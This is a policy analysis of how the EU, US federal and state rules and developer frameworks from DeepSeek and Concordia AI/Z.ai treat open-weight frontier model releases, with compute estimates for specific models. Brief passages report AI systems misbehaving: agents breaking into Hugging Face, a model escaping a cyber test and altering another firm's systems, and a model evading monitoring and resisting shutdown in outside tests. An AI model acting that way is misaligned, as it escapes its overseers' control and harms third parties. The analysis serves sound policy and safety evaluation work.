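The developer can argue that its model does not belong in the tier, but it has the burden of proof and must keep meeting its duties in the meantime. Citing safeguards does not help, which is sensible for open weights. The developer has a better chance if it can show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission does not tie "high-impact" to a fixed level of capability and expects the threshold to rise as models improve. If open-weight models stay a few months behind the best closed ones, their developers may therefore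 always be able to argue that their models are not among the most advanced, however dangerous those models become.

Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists the extra duties under Article 55: evaluating the model (including with adversarial tests), assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against cyberattacks. The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice.

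### What the Code of Practice adds before release

A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter must write a framework that sets out how it will assess risks and which levels it will accept. Before it places a model on the market, it must assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and it may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators.

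The company then explains its decision in a Model Report. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, should normally receive this report by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can have up to 15 more working days if it hands over an interim report at once. An open-weight model can be downloaded thousands of times in those extra days, before the full report arrives.

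The public sees much less. Signatories must publish a summary of the framework and the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive details. Under the Code, the AI Office would therefore receive much of what was missing from Inkling's model card, such as the evidence behind a claim of low marginal risk, but others might not. The Act also provides for a public list of the models in the tier, but a security team cannot learn what a model can do from its name on a list.

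In a staged release, a developer may justify offering a model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse, and then publish the weights some weeks later. The Code requires a new report if the original justification no longer holds. Publishing the weights should usually trigger this requirement, because any argument based on monitoring or filters stops applying.

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the Code and reports that Meta has not signed. Her partial list includes no Chinese developer. Companies that have not signed have the same legal duties but must show by other means that they comply. The Commission warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

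### Estimating Beam's training compute

Reflection disclosed enough about Beam for outsiders to attempt the calculation. Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026) gives 23.8 trillion tokens for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The usual approximation is six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, P has to be the active parameters. With 23 billion active parameters, the result is

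6 × (23 × 10^9) × (23.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24,

about a third of the threshold. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a more exact figure of 23.4 billion, which hardly changes this.

Someone who knew only Beam's total of 501 billion parameters and used that instead would get 7.2 × 10^25 operations and conclude that Beam was far over the threshold. A smaller error could also change the result for Kimi K3. One article estimated before the release that K3 had 50 billion active parameters, but the true figure is 104 billion. If Moonshot used as many tokens as Reflection, which is only an assumption, K3's pre-training would come to 7.1 × 10^24 operations with the estimate, below the threshold, and 1.5 × 10^25 with the true figure, above it.

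Pre-training was only part of the work on Beam. According to Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026), Reflection then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its grades. It used about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and generated more than 100 million attempts. For cases like this the Commission suggests a second formula:

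C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the share of that speed actually used. Four weeks are 2.42 million seconds. A GB300 can do roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so at full speed the run would have come to 6.4 × 10^25. No real run gets close to that, and Reflection's utilisation is the unknown.

| Assumed utilisation | Reinforcement learning | Total with pre-training |
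|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2 × 10^24 | 6.5 × 10^24 |
| 10% | 6.4 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| 20% | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |

The total passes 10^25 at a utilisation of just under 11 percent. The Commission assumes 50 percent in its examples, but those are ordinary training runs. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating attempts one token at a time or waiting for programs to finish, which leaves most of their arithmetic capacity idle. If Reflection ran the chips at 8-bit precision, their peak speed would double and about 5 percent utilisation would be enough.

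The number of attempts allows a rough check on the total. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six more. If Reflection trained once on every token of 100 million attempts, the attempts would have to average about 360,000 tokens for the total to reach the threshold. That is long even for long programming tasks, and Reflection trained Beam to avoid needlessly long answers. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, the total would be only 5.1 × 10^24 operations. This check probably underestimates the total because it leaves out the computation needed to read files and to relate distant parts of a long text. Even so, it makes a total below the threshold look more plausible than the table alone does.

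Reflection could use its own records to estimate training compute accurately enough for the Commission, which accepts estimates within 30 percent of the true figure. An outsider's estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of five.

### Which computing counts

Even a perfect record of what the chips did would not settle Beam's legal position. The Commission generally counts all computing that contributed to a model's abilities. This includes generating private training data, even data the developer later discarded, so it should also include the attempts made during reinforcement learning. Testing the finished model does not count.

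Under an exception for distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, the developer need not count the computing that went into the "parent" models. Reflection trained a separate model for safety and alignment from the same starting checkpoint as its main model and combined the two by distillation. The four weeks of reinforcement learning may therefore legally count as training for a parent of Beam rather than for Beam itself.

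Whether the reinforcement learning run counts towards Beam's training compute seems to depend on which weights Reflection used to start the distillation. If it started from the weights that run produced, the run counts, because the Commission includes the compute behind any weights a developer builds on. If it started from the pre-trained checkpoint, Reflection can argue that only pre-training and the distillation count, which might leave Beam well below 10^25. Neither press account of the October announcement reports which weights Reflection used.

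A weakness in the rules is that two developers could use the same amount of computing and end up with equally capable models, yet only one would have to assess its model for systemic risk, because they arranged their training steps differently. The Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, and it says the list of exceptions may change.

Reflection published Beam's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence on 16 October (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). If Beam's training compute was below the threshold, that licence should exempt the company from the documentation duties. If it was above, Reflection would have had to give the Commission a notification, full documentation and a risk assessment before anyone could download the model.

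Whether someone who modifies an open-weight model takes on duties of their own also depends on training compute. As a rule of thumb, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of the compute used to train the original. For Beam, a third of the pre-training compute alone would be about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of this, so someone who publishes a copy without refusals would normally have no duties under these articles. The rule of thumb stands in for a broader test of whether the change significantly affects the model's abilities or systemic risk. A copy without refusals might meet that test, but the Commission would have to depart from its own threshold to say so.

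### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawing a model is much less effective once people have copies of its weights.

The Commission's power to evaluate models is more promising. It considers a model's life to begin with pre-training and expects evaluations throughout, so it could ask to test a model before the weights are public. It may not have enough staff to do this often. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36.

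The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some dealt with safety, security and independent evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Exempt open models need such a summary too, so open-weight developers could well be among those companies, but the Commission has not named them.

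No decision on an open-weight release seems to have followed by early December, when Mätzler was writing. The Commission has apparently not said publicly whether Moonshot's or Z.ai's clause disqualifies them from the exemption, or whether Reflection's reinforcement learning counts towards the threshold, so for now developers can choose the interpretation that suits them.

Members of the public can do little to force a decision. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the general complaints tool does not cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55. Companies that build on a model can complain about its developer through a separate channel, and people with inside knowledge can report anonymously. An independent researcher who suspects that a developer skipped its risk assessment can use neither option, though a company that builds on the model could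 take up the complaint.

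## Government testing in the United States and its treatment of open weights

The duties the EU imposes on developers of the most capable models apply whether or not they publish the weights. The United States has a voluntary federal programme for testing such models before release, but by every account it excludes open-weight models. The government has not published the programme's terms, so outsiders know about it mainly from an executive order and from people briefed at White House meetings on 4 August 2026.

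### What the June order set up

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack, and to design a voluntary framework for developers.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether its model counts. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order does not authorise anyone to require a licence or approval before a developer publishes a model.

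An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so a developer that follows the whole sequence releases it in stages, first to the government, then to the partners and finally to the public.

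The order mentions only access to the model, not the developer's own test results, the architecture or the training data. It does not specify whether testers get the weights or just an interface, and testers with only an interface could not do tampering tests. The classified benchmark covers only hacking, not biological or chemical weapons.

### What people at the briefing learned

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account of the framework, citing several people briefed on the meetings. The table compares that account with the published order.

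| | Executive order, 2 June | Framework, as described on 4 August |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Open-weight models | No mention | Excluded; nothing in the framework restricts them once released |
| Who is involved | The NSA's director decides which models count, after consulting other officials | Officials from several parts of the administration review the model |
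| Government access | Up to 30 days before the trusted partners | A 30-day review, preferably of a near-final version |
| Security | Protection for secrets and intellectual property | High-security storage, limited staff access and detailed logs |

The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that developers and the White House might therefore disagree about which models it covers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not.

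The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert would catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities check the assessments. Even if the White House admitted open-weight models to the programme, their developers could not currently tell in advance whether a model would meet the standard.

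### The exclusion of Chinese open-weight models

At one of the August meetings, officials told American companies that the government would not test Chinese open-weight models under the framework, according to NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*, a Bloomberg report. Its sources were anonymous, and the White House had no immediate comment. Ramkumar describes the exemption as one for American open models, while Axios reports that it covers open models in general. These accounts are compatible if the framework excludes all open models, but outsiders cannot check this without the framework's text. The executive order does not distinguish between open and closed models or between American and foreign ones.

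The White House has apparently given no public reason for the exclusion. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that week that American open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. His remarks explain why the programme is voluntary, but not why developers of open-weight models cannot take part.

*What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source outside the White House who explained the exclusion by saying that the framework depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government, and that "China doesn't care about that". This is plausible for Moonshot or DeepSeek, but it does not explain why Meta, Nvidia and Reflection were excluded, since they have good reason to care what the American government thinks of them.

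Government testers can still examine an open-weight model despite the exclusion, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3 after Moonshot made it available to everyone. The framework would have given them time to examine it privately before that, and perhaps fuller access.

Officials may have regarded the exclusion as temporary. At the August meeting, they told companies they were considering extending the testing to open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) reported that by 13 August the White House was preparing an extension to powerful open-weight models. No announcement seems to have followed by early December. The policy researcher Sam Hammond has filed a freedom of information request for the framework, arguing that a final decision of this kind is a public record.

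### What early access means for a closed model

Early government access can slow the release of a closed model. Ramkumar reports that OpenAI delayed its latest tools while the administration completed the framework. Although the review is voluntary, executives told him that skipping it would be risky, especially if safety concerns emerged later.

For a closed model, however, testing before release is only the first of several chances to deal with a problem. For example, Meta made Muse Spark 1.1 publicly available through its servers on 9 July 2026. On 5 August, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Meta disclosed that the model had got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's internal systems. Because the weights were private, Meta could still change, restrict or withdraw the model.

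The framework therefore provides early testing for the models whose developers can most easily correct a mistake. The best argument for starting with them is that dangerous abilities usually appear in closed models first. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, as UK AISI found, the government can learn from testing closed models what people may soon be able to download. But it can't learn from these tests which open-weight model will have those abilities, or when. GLM-5.3's large improvement in exploitation, for example, surprised even its developer.

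### Who tests now

The Commerce Department had been testing models before the order. In May it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its testing centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre is in a weak position. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), published in November, its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also has no permanent leader, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

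The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In August, the month Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, members of Congress began asking why. The halt may explain why no American assessment of that model appeared, although the centre had assessed both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The framework does not replace the published research, because the order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but not for publishing them.

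In September the administration turned to self-regulation. Six companies signed a one-page accord that commits them to internal controls, a team to check those controls, and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

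The accord covers some of what the framework leaves out, because Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed it and all three publish open-weight models. Reflection and the Chinese developers did not sign. The accord's controls include monitoring models during training and deployment, but developers cannot monitor downloaded copies. For open weights, the audits will therefore be useful mainly if the auditors examine a model before its release and consider what people could do with a modified version.

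### The letter against restrictions

Nvidia and 24 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July 2026. The letter followed reports four days earlier that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The first version, on Nvidia's site, lists Meta, Mistral and Reflection among the signatories, and all three had open-weight models to promote that autumn. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

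In the letter, Nvidia and the other signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once they are public and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a prohibition, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need comparable models.

An incident that same month supports them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the company's requests for help analysing the attack. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, Hugging Face completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own servers. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, and Mitchell dates the agents' hacking to 9–13 July. If a 30-day review had held the weights back until 16 July, Hugging Face might have had to start with an older model.

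This is a good argument against a ban or a long delay, but a weaker one against testing. Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run itself, and a model that had passed a test would have worked just as well.

The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That can work for a closed model, because the developer can respond when the first harm occurs. With open weights, people already have copies by the time real-world harm occurs, so the principle works only if a dangerous test result counts as a demonstration. The signatories do not say whether it does, though they call for public investment in evaluation frameworks.

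### Amodei's alternative

Anthropic's refusal to sign led critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, to accuse it of using safety concerns to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, he also opposed banning American use of Chinese models, arguing that people who mean harm are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

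Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei instead wants controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

Mandatory testing most directly addresses the problem that nobody can recall weights once they are published. The testing would have to happen before publication, and someone would need the power to stop a release after a bad result. Unlike a ban, it would still allow harmless models to be released.

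A testing requirement has the same weakness that Amodei identifies in a ban, which is that an American rule does not bind a laboratory in Beijing. If Moonshot ignored the test and published anyway, people who mean harm could download the model as easily as before. Controls on chips and distillation are meant to limit what such a laboratory can build, but they may not work well. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. If he is right, and Moonshot also distilled American models as US officials claim, it got round both kinds of control and published the most capable open-weight model of its day.

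### The case for including open-weight models in the review

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt open-weight models from review. He thinks lobbying by Nvidia and other companies partly explains the exemption. He asks why Meta's plan to publish the weights of a newer Muse Spark should excuse that model from the tests that Muse Spark 1.1 needed.

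Some people object that testing an open-weight model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. This is a poor answer because the owner of a closed model can refuse to fine-tune it and close accounts.

Testers should instead remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can still do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. MacCarthy mentions a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards how to make poliovirus for a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy does not report whether the answer was accurate, which a proper test would check. If a model can't give useful help even without its safeguards, publishing it adds little danger of this kind, but if it can, its refusals with the safeguards in place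 are no reason to publish it.

MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail. He argues that it could enforce a ban through platforms such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He concedes that people could still find copies, but says a ban would drive the model underground, as bans on other illegal goods have done.

Once a model's weights are published, the effect of a ban on hosting it depends on the model's size. A ban would keep most people from using Kimi K3, which is too large for them to run at home, but not a smaller model like Muse Glimmer. It would do little to stop a state or a well-funded group from using either model. The ban would be far more effective if models were tested before publication and a failing model never left the developer's servers.

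MacCarthy proposes requiring foreign developers to comply with American safety rules as a condition of access to the American market. This would give Moonshot some reason to comply, since its licence suggests that it wants income from large cloud companies. A developer that gives its model away and doesn't need American customers would have less reason to. Last year the government discussed a related measure, which would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. That would give hosts a strong reason to demand test results, but they could demand them only for models they wanted to host.

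### Antitrust protection in return for tested releases

The Manhattan Institute, a think tank in New York, would rather reward open releases than restrict them. American AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. Under the institute's proposal, a company that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

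The proposal's main purpose is to win back users from Chinese developers. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American ones. The institute blames this partly on irregular American releases, which make it hard for businesses to plan.

The proposal suits open weights better than a scheme that acts on harm after release, because the evaluation happens before publication and decides whether the model is published. The proposal also gives companies a reason to accept evaluation without being legally required to. But a schedule creates pressure to pass, because a company that fails could miss a promised release, and the evaluators would know how much depended on their verdict. A rule that suspends the deadline after a failed test and lets the company keep its protection would reduce this pressure, but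 the company might then have too little reason to build a model that passes.

A second difficulty is that the released models must beat Chinese alternatives. Their developers could not then argue that people can already download something equally capable, so the evaluators would need a fixed limit on dangerous ability. The institute believes a model can be strong enough to compete, safe enough to publish and no threat to its developer's trade secrets, but accepts that the range of such models may be narrow.

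### What states require developers to publish

Without a comprehensive federal law, states have begun to regulate the most capable models, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted in June. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it makes such a model available. If the developer and its affiliates earn more than $500 million a year, it must also publish a safety framework and summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks, including any work by outside evaluators.

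New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. It also requires them to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The California law covers open weights, because it counts letting others copy or modify a model as making it available. It would have required a company in Thinking Machines' position to publish more than a one-sentence summary of its testers' findings, if the company and the model were large enough. But the company can publish its report on the same day as the weights, which leaves outsiders no time to check it before release.

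The law does not exempt developers abroad either, but few of them may reach its threshold. By the approximation used earlier, Kimi K3's pre-training would have exceeded it only if Moonshot had used about

10^26 / (6 × 104 × 10^9) ≈ 1.6 × 10^14 tokens,

or 160 trillion, nearly seven times as many as Reflection used for Beam. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, but Moonshot could still be well below the limit. If a Chinese developer did exceed it, California might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States.

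Congress may replace or strengthen these rules. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only less strict state laws, so states could still demand more. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which improves the bill's chances, though the president could still veto it.

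## What developers have been asked to disclose before publishing weights

California lets a developer publish its safety report on the same day as the weights, and China does not require one. What outsiders learn before the release depends mostly on what developers have promised or been persuaded to disclose. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework for all developers of leading open-weight models. They want auditors to examine such a model before its release. On 3 December, a year after releasing V3.2 without mentioning any safety tests, DeepSeek published a policy on when it will release a model's weights. It promises mainly to test its own models and record its reasoning.

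### What DeepSeek has promised

DeepSeek's document is a public summary of an internal framework, according to Zhao (2026) in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*. It may describe what the company was already doing. In September 2025, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for frontier risks. V3.2 came out less than three months later, so DeepSeek probably tested that model too, though one anonymous source is weak evidence.

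The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. DeepSeek defines loss of control as a situation in which humans can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. This includes cases where a model copies or improves itself, deceives people, resists changes to its goals or seeks power.

In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people and tends to do so from one that merely can. This distinction matters less for open weights than for a hosted model, because someone planning a cyberattack supplies the intention, and anyone with the weights can train new tendencies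 into the model. Asking about inclination is more useful for preventing accidents among people who use the model unchanged.

DeepSeek assesses the release of weights separately from access through its website or API. Approval for hosted access does not authorise the company to publish the weights (Exame, 2026). Every model considered for open release must also be tested without the filters that run on DeepSeek's servers, because the downloaded weights don't include them.

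The results place a model in one of three levels. DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading models available only through their developers' servers.

| Level | Ability in a given risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Comparison with DeepSeek's red lines, strict safeguards and committee approval; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
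| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Committee approval, and an internal record showing a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines |

DeepSeek gives a model a separate level in each area, so a model could be L1 for manipulation and L3 for hacking. Its place in general rankings doesn't affect these levels. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to Ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

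Press accounts differ on how strict the L3 rule is. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and ITHome describe a ban on publishing the weights without a documented margin. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) quotes wording under which DeepSeek "may" stop such a release. Publishing without the margin would break DeepSeek's policy if the rule is a ban, but not if it only gives DeepSeek the option to stop the release.

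### Where the levels would have put earlier models

GLM-5.3, an earlier release, would have been an L2 model for cyberattacks if judged on ExploitBench alone. It scored 54.4 percent on this test of Chrome browser flaws, compared with 32.2 percent for Kimi K3, the strongest comparable open-weight model, and 78.0 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5, the top closed model.

Suppose another model scored 50 percent. On 24 August 2026, the day before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, that model would also have been at L2. Two days later it would have been just as capable of attacking a company, but it would have been at L1, and DeepSeek would no longer have had to compare it with a red line or get its committee's approval.

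This makes some sense, because a person who can already download GLM-5.3 gains little from a slightly weaker model. An L1 release also can't raise the highest ability available for download, since by definition a stronger open-weight model already exists. The baseline rises only when somebody publishes a model at L2 or L3, and DeepSeek requires a comparison with its red lines at both levels. That addresses the problem of small steps better than relying on marginal risk alone.

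The levels measure what a model can do, but apparently not how many people can run it. A 30-billion-parameter model that scored 50 percent on the same test would be at L1 after 25 August, even though far more people could run it than could run GLM-5.3.

A model's level within a single risk area also depends on how DeepSeek combines the tests. With o3 as the frontier model and the three Chinese models as the open-weight references, the retrained gpt-oss-120b could be placed at any of the three levels. It scored one point above o3 on tacit laboratory knowledge, which would put it at L3. On TroubleshootingBench it scored below o3 but clearly above the other open-weight models, which would put it at L2. Its long answers about biological threats were within the margin of error of the other models' answers, so on that test it could be at L1 or L2.

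### What an outsider could check

To check a level, an outsider would need to know which tests DeepSeek used, which models it compared and how it treated small differences. None of these details appear in press accounts of the policy. DeepSeek has apparently not promised to announce a model's level either, so the public may not know whether a new release was at L1 or L3.

Until DeepSeek releases a model's weights, outsiders can test only the version on its servers. Once the weights are out, they can repeat the tests without the hosted filters. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports an example of testing through the public API, in which Fangcun AI found that V4.1 Flash-1017 could exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. These findings bear on loss of control, and outsiders could compare them with DeepSeek's own results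 if the company published any.

Even DeepSeek's tests may not show what an attacker could do, because removing the filters around a model leaves its trained refusals in place. The press accounts contain no mention of DeepSeek also retraining its models to comply with harmful requests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Without that retraining, a model could score low because it refused to answer, and DeepSeek could mistakenly place it at L1. Retraining of this kind, known as malicious fine-tuning, would address the problem, as would publishing the share of questions the model refused.

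The committee is no easier to check. According to Liu, it has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from DeepSeek's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It invites outside experts when it considers this necessary. Most members therefore work for the company whose release they must approve, and some presumably work on the product.

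The red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still taking shape, as Actualno reports from DeepSeek's own text. This is understandable, since nobody has an agreed measure of how much help with a biological weapon is too much. But it makes the margin of safety at L3 very hard to assess. Let r be DeepSeek's estimate of the remaining risk, u the amount by which that estimate might be too low, and L the red line. A cautious developer would publish only if

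r + u < L.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the red line is at 10 and the estimated risk is 7. The model is safely below the line if the estimate could be too low by 2, but not if it could be too low by 4. Tse and colleagues argue that risk estimates are more uncertain for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because much depends on whether the safeguards survive further training. DeepSeek would therefore need a wider margin for weights than for its API. An outsider who sees none of the estimated risk, its uncertainty or the red line can't tell whether DeepSeek left that margin.

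DeepSeek could make the policy much easier to check without revealing anything dangerous. When it first offers a model on its servers, it could publish the model's level in each area, the names of the tests, and the models it used for comparison. Outsiders could then test the claimed levels before the weights came out.

### What Concordia AI and Z.ai ask for

Tse and colleagues intend their framework only for the narrow group of open-weight models whose abilities in dangerous areas approach or match the best available, and want to leave other open releases alone. Their recommendations cover the stages from before a model's training until after its release, and adapt an earlier framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Much of that earlier framework depended on the developer being able to check users' identities, filter requests and withdraw a model, none of which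 is possible with a downloaded copy.

Under the framework, an assessor considers four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the harm. Risk becomes unacceptable when the first three outweigh the fourth, though the framework sets no numerical threshold. The people who might misuse the model fall into the four groups described earlier, from ordinary users to well-resourced actors. A closed model's developer can try to exclude some of them, but an open release reaches all of them at once. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

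The framework is a reasonable way to think about a release, but two careful assessors could use it to reach opposite conclusions from the same test results. Whether a model is acceptable could also change from year to year, or differ between neighbouring countries if one has stronger cyber defences. People in both countries can download the weights, so the developer presumably has to consider the less prepared one, but the framework does not settle this.

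The assessment puts a model in one of three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for copies without safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation.
- In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages. It can, for example, admit vetted researchers first or offer hosted access while it considers publishing the weights.
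- In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones the release until it has assessed the model again.

A developer cannot rely on refusals, because the green zone mentions copies without safeguards. Tse and colleagues therefore ask for two kinds of analysis. One, a worst-case analysis, covers retraining, direct edits to the weights, compression, merging with other models and several other changes. They consider worst-case tests under malicious fine-tuning necessary before an open release, and want auditors to have full access to the weights and the model's internal signals.

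The marginal analysis compares the model with existing tools and closed models. A release that exceeds the best closed models calls for the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that equals them calls for standard tests, and one well behind them needs only simplified testing. Kimi K3 was ahead of other open-weight models at exploiting browser flaws but well behind the best closed models, so it could qualify for simplified testing under the framework. DeepSeek's policy is stricter in this respect and would have placed it at L2.

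The two documents also differ on loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks that open release makes worse because they see no substantial evidence that it belongs there. Fangcun's results give some reason to reconsider that omission. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown largely stopped DeepSeek's model from resisting it. A host can add that instruction for all its users, but anyone who downloads the weights has to know about it and add it themselves.

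One of the framework's most useful rules is that a developer should repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or release method. Repeating them would have caught the jump in hacking skill between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The rule also covers a move from hosted access to open weights, even if the model itself doesn't change.

Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. They say that vetted security partners evaluated the model first, broader access and the API followed, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. Reports from August describe a less orderly release, in which subscribers could use GLM-5.3 on the day of the announcement, though the partners may have started earlier. Tse and colleagues don't give the partners' findings either, and Z.ai helped write the framework that presents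 its release as good practice.

### Documents before the weights or with them

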